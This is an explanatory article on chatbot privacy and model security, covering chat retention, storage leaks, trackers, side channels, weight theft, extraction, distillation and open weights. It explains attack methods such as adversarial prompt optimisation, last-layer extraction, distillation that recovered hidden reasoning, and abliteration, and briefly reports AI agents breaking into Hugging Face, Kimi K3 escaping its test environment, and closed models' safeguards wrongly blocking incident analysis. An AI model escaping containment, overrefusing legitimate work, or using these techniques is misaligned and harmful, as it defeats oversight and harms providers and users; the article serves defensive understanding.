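Many people reach a model through another company's app or through a reseller that offers several models under one subscription. The app company or reseller receives the messages first and can keep its own copy, whatever the model's developer does with the text. Similarly, Gemini users can build and share small apps in Canvas, and Google warns that an app's creator can see whatever other people enter into it.

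Courts can also order a provider to keep or hand over logs, as one did with OpenAI.

### How long providers keep chats

The three largest chatbot providers have superficially similar retention rules. The table compares their rules for personal accounts as of late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

| Type of chat | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
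|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit, but the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed | No fixed limit | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years |

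All three providers make exceptions for legal and security reasons. OpenAI's 30-day limit also doesn't apply to chats it has already stripped of identifiers and separated from the user's account. Files can outlast the chat too. If the nurse uploaded the discharge letter and ChatGPT saved it to her library, the letter stays there after she deletes the chat, until she deletes it separately.

OpenAI has separate rules for training on chats. It may train on personal chats, depending on the user's settings, but according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it doesn't train on temporary ones unless the user saves them. By default, it doesn't train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

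Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if the user turned the setting on, but now may do so unless the user turns it off. The change took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. For users who allow training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of their chats in its training pipeline for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training runs, but not out of one that has already begun.

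Companies may train on some chats even when the user has opted out. Anthropic may use chats flagged by its safety systems to train models for its safeguards team, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Google doesn't train on temporary chats, or on other chats while "Keep activity" is off, unless the user submits feedback. Feedback about one answer can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, even unrelated private ones, and Google may keep them for up to three years.

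### Misconfigured storage

The largest known leaks of chats came from storage that its owners had left open. According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, 302.ai, which resells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, left a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, open to anyone on the internet. The bucket contained 17.6 million files, and images, video and audio took up almost all of its 22.72 terabytes. The more than 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files but included the most private material. They recorded prompts, replies and times, and some contained birth dates and home addresses.

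Some of the chats came from other companies' customers. A sex doll manufacturer had used 302.ai to run its support chatbot, and the bucket contained some of those conversations. These customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews, which reported the leak in October 2026, found the bucket on 2 August, notified the company on 11 August and saw that the bucket was closed on 8 September. The response took four weeks, although TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* called it prompt. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals downloaded anything. It is unclear how long the bucket had been open before August.

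Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with more than 50 million users, had a similar fault in its database. In early 2026 Fox News reported that a security researcher who goes by Harry could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He analysed a sample of about 60,000 users and more than a million messages to confirm the scale. Users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly and how to write a suicide note.

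The app stored its data in Firebase, a Google service that lets a phone app read a database directly. The developer has to write rules for which records each user can read. If the rules are too loose, an outsider can sign in as an ordinary user and read everyone else's records.

Chat & Ask AI offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the app's publisher, Codeway, stored the conversations. Choosing a model whose developer has strict retention rules would therefore not have protected users. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes messages sent through its API within 30 days, but this doesn't affect the copy that the app keeps.

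Bugs in a provider's own software can also expose conversation data, though on a smaller scale. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

### Shared links in search results

When a user presses "share" on a conversation, the chatbot puts a copy at a separate web address. In July 2026 Reddit users discovered that a Google search restricted to Claude's site brought up many of these copies. The BBC, in a report republished by Hiru News, put the number at more than 200, while The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* mentioned thousands. Some were CVs with names and contact details, and others included transcripts of private conversations from healthcare research. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) added that some reportedly contained the keys to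 cryptocurrency wallets.

Anthropic replied that shared links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves", and that it doesn't give search engines lists of chats. It told Axios that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as on a forum (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). Google said website owners decide whether search engines may list their pages.

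Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Users of Claude's share option were told that "anyone with the link" could view the chat, with no mention of search engines. Any recipient can also pass the link on, so someone other than its creator might make it public, such as a colleague who pastes it into a public forum to ask a question.

Website owners can prevent this by adding a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines not to list the page. The Decoder reported that Claude's shared pages apparently lacked one. The risk was well known by then. According to Nolan, Google had listed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in the same way, and Claude had the same problem a year earlier. In August 2025, the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* put the number for Grok, xAI's chatbot, at nearly 300,000.

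The Claude chats soon disappeared from Google but stayed longer in Bing and Brave search results. Many of the links still worked for anyone who had them, and other people had already saved copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. Users can withdraw a link in Claude's privacy settings, but this doesn't delete other people's copies.

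### Trackers on the chat page

Many websites load small programs from other companies to count visitors, measure how well ads work or replay what users did. These trackers run inside the page and can read its contents. In May 2026 Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites, 25 for general use and 17 for education, health or law. They created accounts, accepted cookie requests, asked prepared questions and moved between conversations. Then they searched all outgoing traffic for the text of their questions and the chat titles.

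The researchers found that 21 of the sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of those also sent prompts word for word. One health chatbot sent a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and legal chatbots sent prompts about the user's immigration status.

The main cause is how these sites use page titles. On a news site, the title is a headline, so a tracker that reports it reveals only which article somebody opened. A chatbot site typically treats each conversation as a page and uses a summary of the user's question as its title, so the same tracker reports that summary.

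To find out when the leaks happened, the researchers tested nine of the general sites more closely, using a browser that recorded everything the programs on each page did. All nine leaked a title when the user opened an earlier conversation. Six leaked something as soon as the user sent a prompt, so an audit that tested only that step would have missed the other three. On the writing site Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring web traffic.

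Two other mechanisms exposed the prompts themselves. You.com put each prompt in the page's web address, which trackers routinely collect, and sent it to Google in an average of 92 requests. Microsoft Clarity, a tool for replaying visits to a site, reads the text on the page and so captured prompts on ZenoChat and Writesonic.

Eleven of the 13 general sites that leaked chats also sent the user's email address, which can link the chat to a name. On eight of them, the same company received both the address and the chat. AI Lawyer sent the title and the address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Instead of the address, some sites sent a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from it. This offers little protection from a large advertising company, which can hash every address it already has and look for a match.

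The study doesn't show what the recipients did with the text. The researchers tested only free web versions, from one place in the United States, and accepted tracking each time. The sites might leak less about users who refuse cookies, and phone apps may behave differently. The 21 sites did not include Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot.

These leaks are easy to fix. ChatGPT was sending titles to a Meta tracker, but OpenAI removed its trackers during the study, and xAI removed Grok's. TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. Several other operators promise in their privacy notices not to share user data for targeted advertising, even though trackers were collecting text from their sites' chats. Bekos and colleagues suggest that the operators may not fully account for what the trackers collect.

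### Clues from packet sizes and response times

An attacker can also learn about a chat without access to the page or any stored file, because encryption hides the words of a message but not its approximate length. Most chatbots send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. If each packet contains one token, a listener on the same network can subtract the fixed overhead from each packet's size to get the length of every token in order.

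The sequence of token lengths in a chatbot's reply limits what the reply could be. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess replies from their token lengths, accurately reconstructing 29% of the replies and inferring the topic of 55%.

Sending several tokens in each packet makes this harder, but packet sizes and timing can still reveal the topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, trained programs to recognise encrypted conversations about a chosen subject, such as money laundering. Across 28 models, the programs often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations a program finds with how many of the conversations it flags are correct.

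A high score can mislead when the subject is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and a program wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or allowed for this by setting the threshold very high. For many models, the program then raised no false alarms in a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, but it found only 5% to 20% of the targets. A government could still use such a program to identify some of the people who ask about a forbidden subject.

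Providers can add random padding to each packet, send larger groups of tokens or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely.

Response times can reveal parts of other users' prompts if users share a cache. The cache saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second reply starts sooner. An attacker can send a guess and time the reply. An unusually fast start suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

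In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues compared response times for repeated and new prompts and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, reused cached calculations across customers. They did not measure how often an attacker could recover a stranger's words. The attacker has to guess the start of the prompt while its calculations are still in the cache, which is easier for a standard form than for a personal letter. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this leak but means repeating some calculations.

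### What happens to chats that somebody records today

An attacker who can't read an encrypted chat now can store it and try to decrypt it later. When a browser connects to a chatbot, the two computers first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over the open network, then encrypt the messages with that key. An attacker who recorded the whole connection and later breaks the public-key step can recover the key and read the chat.

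On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* reported.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on mathematical problems related to ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM's weakest version. A recorded chat that used ML-KEM therefore remains protected against any known attack.

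The second discovery, which is still secret, concerns encryption that businesses and governments use now. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called it "valid" but gave no details, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. US agencies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the discovery brings forward the date when older recordings become readable.

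The risk to a particular chat depends on how the two computers agreed on the key. Whitehouse said that 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* gives 73% for traffic from human users through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web. Both figures are for general traffic, so the share for chatbots may differ. An old browser or an outdated office network can leave a user without this protection even when the provider supports it.

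Improving encryption later, or deleting a chat from the provider's systems, doesn't protect a copy that somebody has already recorded. An intelligence service is unlikely to find most people's chats worth storing for years, but it might keep a journalist's conversation about a source. Someone who discusses an HIV diagnosis today may still want it kept secret in 2045, ten years after the NCSC's target date for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

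The NCSC advises organisations to adopt its post-quantum settings for web connections now. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends another option, a hybrid scheme that combines several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them.

### Which safeguards help against which leaks

Storing less is the strongest protection against a storage breach. Anthropic's business customers, for example, can sign a zero-retention agreement. But users then lose their history, and the provider loses evidence of abuse. Storing less also doesn't stop trackers, which take the text from the user's browser, and it doesn't protect a reseller's copy. To limit what trackers collect, Bekos and colleagues recommend vaguer titles and analytics tools that leave out the content of chats. Users can also block tracking scripts in their browsers.

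Shorter retention limits how much a breach exposes. Suppose people send about the same number of chats every day, the provider deletes each one after R days, and the storage stays open for D days. Then:

days of chats exposed = R + D

302.ai's bucket was open for at least 37 days, from the day Cybernews found it to the day Cybernews saw that it was closed. A leak of that length would expose 67 days of chats with 30-day retention, and 585 days with Gemini's default retention of 18 months, or about 548 days.

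The formula leaves out exceptions that often cover the most sensitive chats. If a safety system flags a conversation because it mentions suicide or violence, Anthropic can keep it for two years, even after the user deletes it. Providers need these records to recognise repeat offenders and respond to the police.

Encryption protects chats on the network and on a stolen disk, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leaks at 302.ai or Chat & Ask AI. A cloud service that encrypts its disks still decrypts a file for anyone the access rules allow to read it, and 302.ai's rules allowed everyone. The company could have encrypted the logs itself and kept the keys elsewhere, but its software would still have needed those keys to show users their history. A provider also normally has to decrypt a prompt to answer it, although some systems can process text that their operator can't read.

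Access records work best against insiders. OpenAI says it logs every time an employee opens user content, which makes casual snooping riskier and lets an investigator work out what a rogue employee saw. Such records don't stop outsiders, but they can help establish the damage afterwards. At 302.ai, a complete record of downloads would show whether anyone other than Cybernews had copied the files.

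As with training data, removing identifiers helps less than it seems to. Google disconnects a chat from the account before outside reviewers see it, but a CV pasted into the chat still contains a name and work history. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from her searches. Chats usually contain much more detail than search queries.

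Removing identifiers can also make a chat harder to delete, because deleting it in ChatGPT doesn't remove a copy that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account.

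## Why are model weights kept secret, and how well are they guarded?

While a leaked log mainly harms the people whose chats it contains, stolen weights harm the provider that paid to produce them, and possibly strangers whom the thief uses the model to attack. The thief also gets an exact copy of the model to study, which makes it easier to attack the provider's own chatbot.

### What a thief gains

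Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cited an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to the Greek news site Protothema.

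To run a stolen model, a thief needs only enough computers and the model's architecture (the plan of its calculations), which an expert may be able to work out from the weights. But stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the knowledge needed to train the next model, which is spread across code, documents and employees' memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of this knowledge can leak through a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

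Most of a provider's safeguards are part of its service rather than the weights, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. They include filters on prompts and replies, account bans and staff who investigate abuse. Just Security gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic could discover and cut off only because the group was using a model that Anthropic ran itself. The model's trained refusal of dangerous requests is in the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with a little more training.

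Weights also make other attacks easier. An attacker who has the weights, known as white-box access, can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a chosen reply, while an ordinary user sees only the replies. A program can then improve the prompt step by step until the model gives the chosen reply. Zou and colleagues did this with open-weight models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and many of the strings they found also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen.

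An attacker who has the weights can also recover memorized text more easily. For example, they can calculate the probability of each candidate phone number directly, instead of sending hundreds of prompts from an account that the provider can block.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta gave it to approved researchers. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

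### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's products, breaking into a building or, at the extreme, a military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

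The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections. RAND defined one security level for each class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
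| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

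Each level also protects against the weaker attackers above it in the table. RAND generally placed a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers could use the attack vector it counters. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for state-level attackers, so a company that aims only for SL3 can leave those eight largely unguarded.

The experts agreed more closely about amateurs and criminals than about states, so SL4 and SL5 are less certain. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which use clues such as a machine's stray signals, and about whether an attacker could have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because states keep most of their successful attacks secret. A state can also cheaply reuse a hacking tool it has already developed, so the full cost of developing the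 tool is a poor guide to whether the state would use it.

The scores also describe a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of operations, as it does with repeated extraction attempts. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. A provider that attracts many attackers therefore needs better protection than it would need against any one of them.

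RAND's levels concern only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A company could reach SL5 and still train its chatbot on tampered data.

### The control sets for SL3 and SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 highly feasible attack vectors and are meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

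A typical SL3 measure is an interface that resists copying. Researchers need to send prompts to a model or measure its errors, but they rarely need the weights file, so the company can give them access through a program that accepts only a few kinds of request and never releases the file. RAND has also published a general list of controls for model weights, including encryption and role-based access. As with logs, encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk but not necessarily from an intruder on a machine that has decrypted them to run the model.

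The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains only 43 controls, in 10 families, although it is meant to protect against far stronger attackers. This first version covers only buildings, hardware and staff, which a company must plan years ahead. A company can't, for example, quickly turn an ordinary data centre into one that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

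RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the same summer, gives a better idea of what SL5 would involve for a chatbot. It describes a facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. RAND thinks companies could build such centres with existing technology. Training would be harder to isolate, because researchers constantly change the code and the data.

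The SL5 Task Force, which works with about 50 participants from AI labs, government and the chip industry, doesn't expect companies to meet this standard all the time. It wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. But it thinks that, at the current pace, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab gets there (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

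### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the ratings are right, most criminals would fail to steal either company's weights, but a capable state might well succeed. If a company is slightly below SL3, well-organised gangs or its own employees might also succeed. Accounts of the article don't mention any theft.

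OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and was a matter of national security on which companies and governments had to cooperate. Neither company disputed the ratings in the replies that Protothema reported.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)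 reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do much more.

The ratings are close to what Anthropic had already admitted. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the level required.

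Anthropic's public commitments are weaker than its recommendations for the industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it doesn't promise that Anthropic will reach that level alone. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3, to more kinds of misuse. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, not a RAND level.

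Anthropic's reason is that if one company stops to improve its safety while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. This argument is stronger for pausing development than for preventing theft, because a company can lock up its weights without stopping training. It still partly applies to theft, because if a spy could take an equally capable model from a competitor, Anthropic's extra security would protect its business more than the public.

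In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its weights to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but it doesn't promise a particular level of protection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It has drawn up a list of security improvements and wants to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027.

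Anthropic then delayed its next model, partly to protect the weights. The company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers representative of the industry. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how severe each issue was, but it suggests that a determined attacker might have had many openings.

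Less is public about OpenAI's measures. In July 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved internet access. It had also introduced biometric checks and stricter entry rules at data centres. Employees could discuss a secret project only with colleagues who had clearance for it, which helps protect what employees know as well as the files.

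### Slowing down a copy

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so if a company limits how much data can leave the systems that store them, copying them takes a long time and someone has a chance to notice.

If a model has N weights of b bytes each and the connection carries R bits per second, the time to copy it is:

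seconds = 8 × N × b / R

A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many home connections reach, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief could cut that to about 46 days by first rounding each weight to half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse.

A popular chatbot can't run on 1 megabit per second, however. If a million people are reading replies at once, each receiving 25 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, the text alone takes up 800 megabits per second. A thief who hid the weights in an extra 1% of that traffic would have the whole model in less than 12 days, and the increase might not be noticeable.

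The provider can instead limit how fast each machine sends data. A server with 1,000 conversations sends about 0.8 megabits of text per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second is tight but possible. But a thief who controls 100 such servers could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 22 hours. The provider therefore also has to limit the total and check what the traffic contains. Slowing the theft helps only if someone is watching and can cut the connection.

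These limits also don't stop an employee from copying the file to a terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack vector. A backup on an office server or a test copy at a supplier may have none of these limits. A provider still needs copies in several locations to keep the chatbot running if one location fails.

### Recovering parameters through the public interface

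An attacker can also learn something about the weights by using the provider's ordinary service. RAND lists this attack vector as model extraction.

One method uses the last step of inference. By then the model has turned the context into a list of d numbers, called h. It multiplies this list by a table W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token:

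scores = W × h

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while d may be only a few thousand. Every list of scores the model produces is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. An attacker who collects full lists of scores for more than d different prompts will find that only d of them are independent, which reveals d. Factorising the lists then recovers W, except for an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns.

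Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final table of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the unknown mixing. They estimated that the same attack on the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface didn't show the full lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using a setting that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

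The attack recovers only the last layer. In a model with a trillion weights, a last layer with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns would hold about 0.04% of the total, and nobody could run a chatbot with that layer alone. But the attack also reveals the model's width, which companies often keep secret, and it showed that a public interface can leak exact weights. Most of the experts RAND interviewed were very uncertain how feasible attacks specific to AI were at the time or would be in the future.

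### Training a copy on the replies

Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves its replies. The developer then trains another model, the student, to make those replies more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

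The best replies for this purpose include the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, because it gives the student an example of each step as well as the result. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and hides the full text.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. For five of them it gives the number of exchanges, each a request and a reply:

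| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover very different periods, so daily rates are a better comparison. DeepSeek's total works out at about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot's at about 250,000 if its campaign lasted the full three months.

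Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so these companies mostly went through resellers with thousands of fake accounts. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a flaw in how Anthropic hid the reasoning. Each reply contained a coded reference to the hidden text, which the companies saved and got Claude to turn back into the full reasoning in a new session.

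Some of the prompts came from the companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days and displayed Claude's replies as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One engineer's request contained internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. These users' conversations ended up in the logs of a company they had not chosen, much like the chats people typed into apps built on 302.ai.

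All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the seven companies and wants governments to act against distillation. It attributes the campaigns to them "with high confidence", but outsiders can't check the account data. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek by 2025, and Google has also reported distillation attacks.

It is also unclear how much the copies gained. In a July 2026 essay published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of US ones but not level with them. A distilled model doesn't inherit the provider's filters or monitoring. Anthropic's research suggests that it can become better at dangerous biology or hacking even if few of the exchanges it was trained on were about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything.

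Guarding the weights more closely doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because it relies on the chatbot's replies, which are the product being sold. Anthropic looks for groups of linked accounts, uses classifiers to spot requests that look like distillation, and demands proof of identity from customers it finds suspicious. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they can also inconvenience honest customers. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* reports that the White House and Congress have also begun to act, and that proposals include the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

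### The case for publishing weights

Many developers publish their weights. Moonshot does so with its Kimi models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have published some of theirs. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against prohibiting such models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

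CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports an example of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models such as Claude. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

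Amodei replied to the letter a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

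Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. The disagreement depends mainly on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn from a model. The letter's argument is fairly strong for hacking because a software company can often fix a flaw within days, although many users install updates late. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons.

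Once a model's weights are published, people can remove its tendency to refuse requests with a technique called abliteration. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News, though that figure doesn't show how many are capable enough to be dangerous. CBS News also describes a test in which the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to explain how to make bombs and chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence against open weights, because Mindgard did it by manipulating the model's instructions, and people do the same to closed models. But a closed provider can fix the weakness for all its users, while Moonshot, Kimi's developer, can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

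Testing before release matters more for open weights because the developer can't withdraw them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models for four kinds of evaluation suited to such models. Only one family had all four, and most had none. In August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that its new voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends this on the ground that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes it, partly because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, escaped from its test environment as some closed models had.

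Published weights no longer need to be kept confidential. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download, and NIST rates the confidentiality of public information "not applicable". Integrity still matters because users need to know that nobody altered the copy they downloaded, and availability matters to any business that relies on the model. Conversation logs must also stay private. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send its patients' questions to a chatbot provider, but it has to protect the logs itself.

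Training data needs more care when the weights will be public. Anyone can then search the weights for memorized text for as long as they like, so the developer has to remove private material before training. If the hospital fine-tunes the open model on its patients' letters, it has to keep its own version secret, even though the original is free to download.

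## What happens to a chatbot's answers when its training data is tampered with?

Tampering with a chatbot's training data changes its replies, whereas copying the model's weights does not. Data poisoning means placing text in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker may not need to break into the provider's computers to do this, because most of the training data comes from the open web.

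A chatbot picks each token partly by chance, so it can answer the same question in different words each time. Over many attempts, though, each kind of behaviour occurs at a fairly stable rate, which testers can measure. If a bank's chatbot gives no wrong helpline number in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong numbers is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is one in 1,000.

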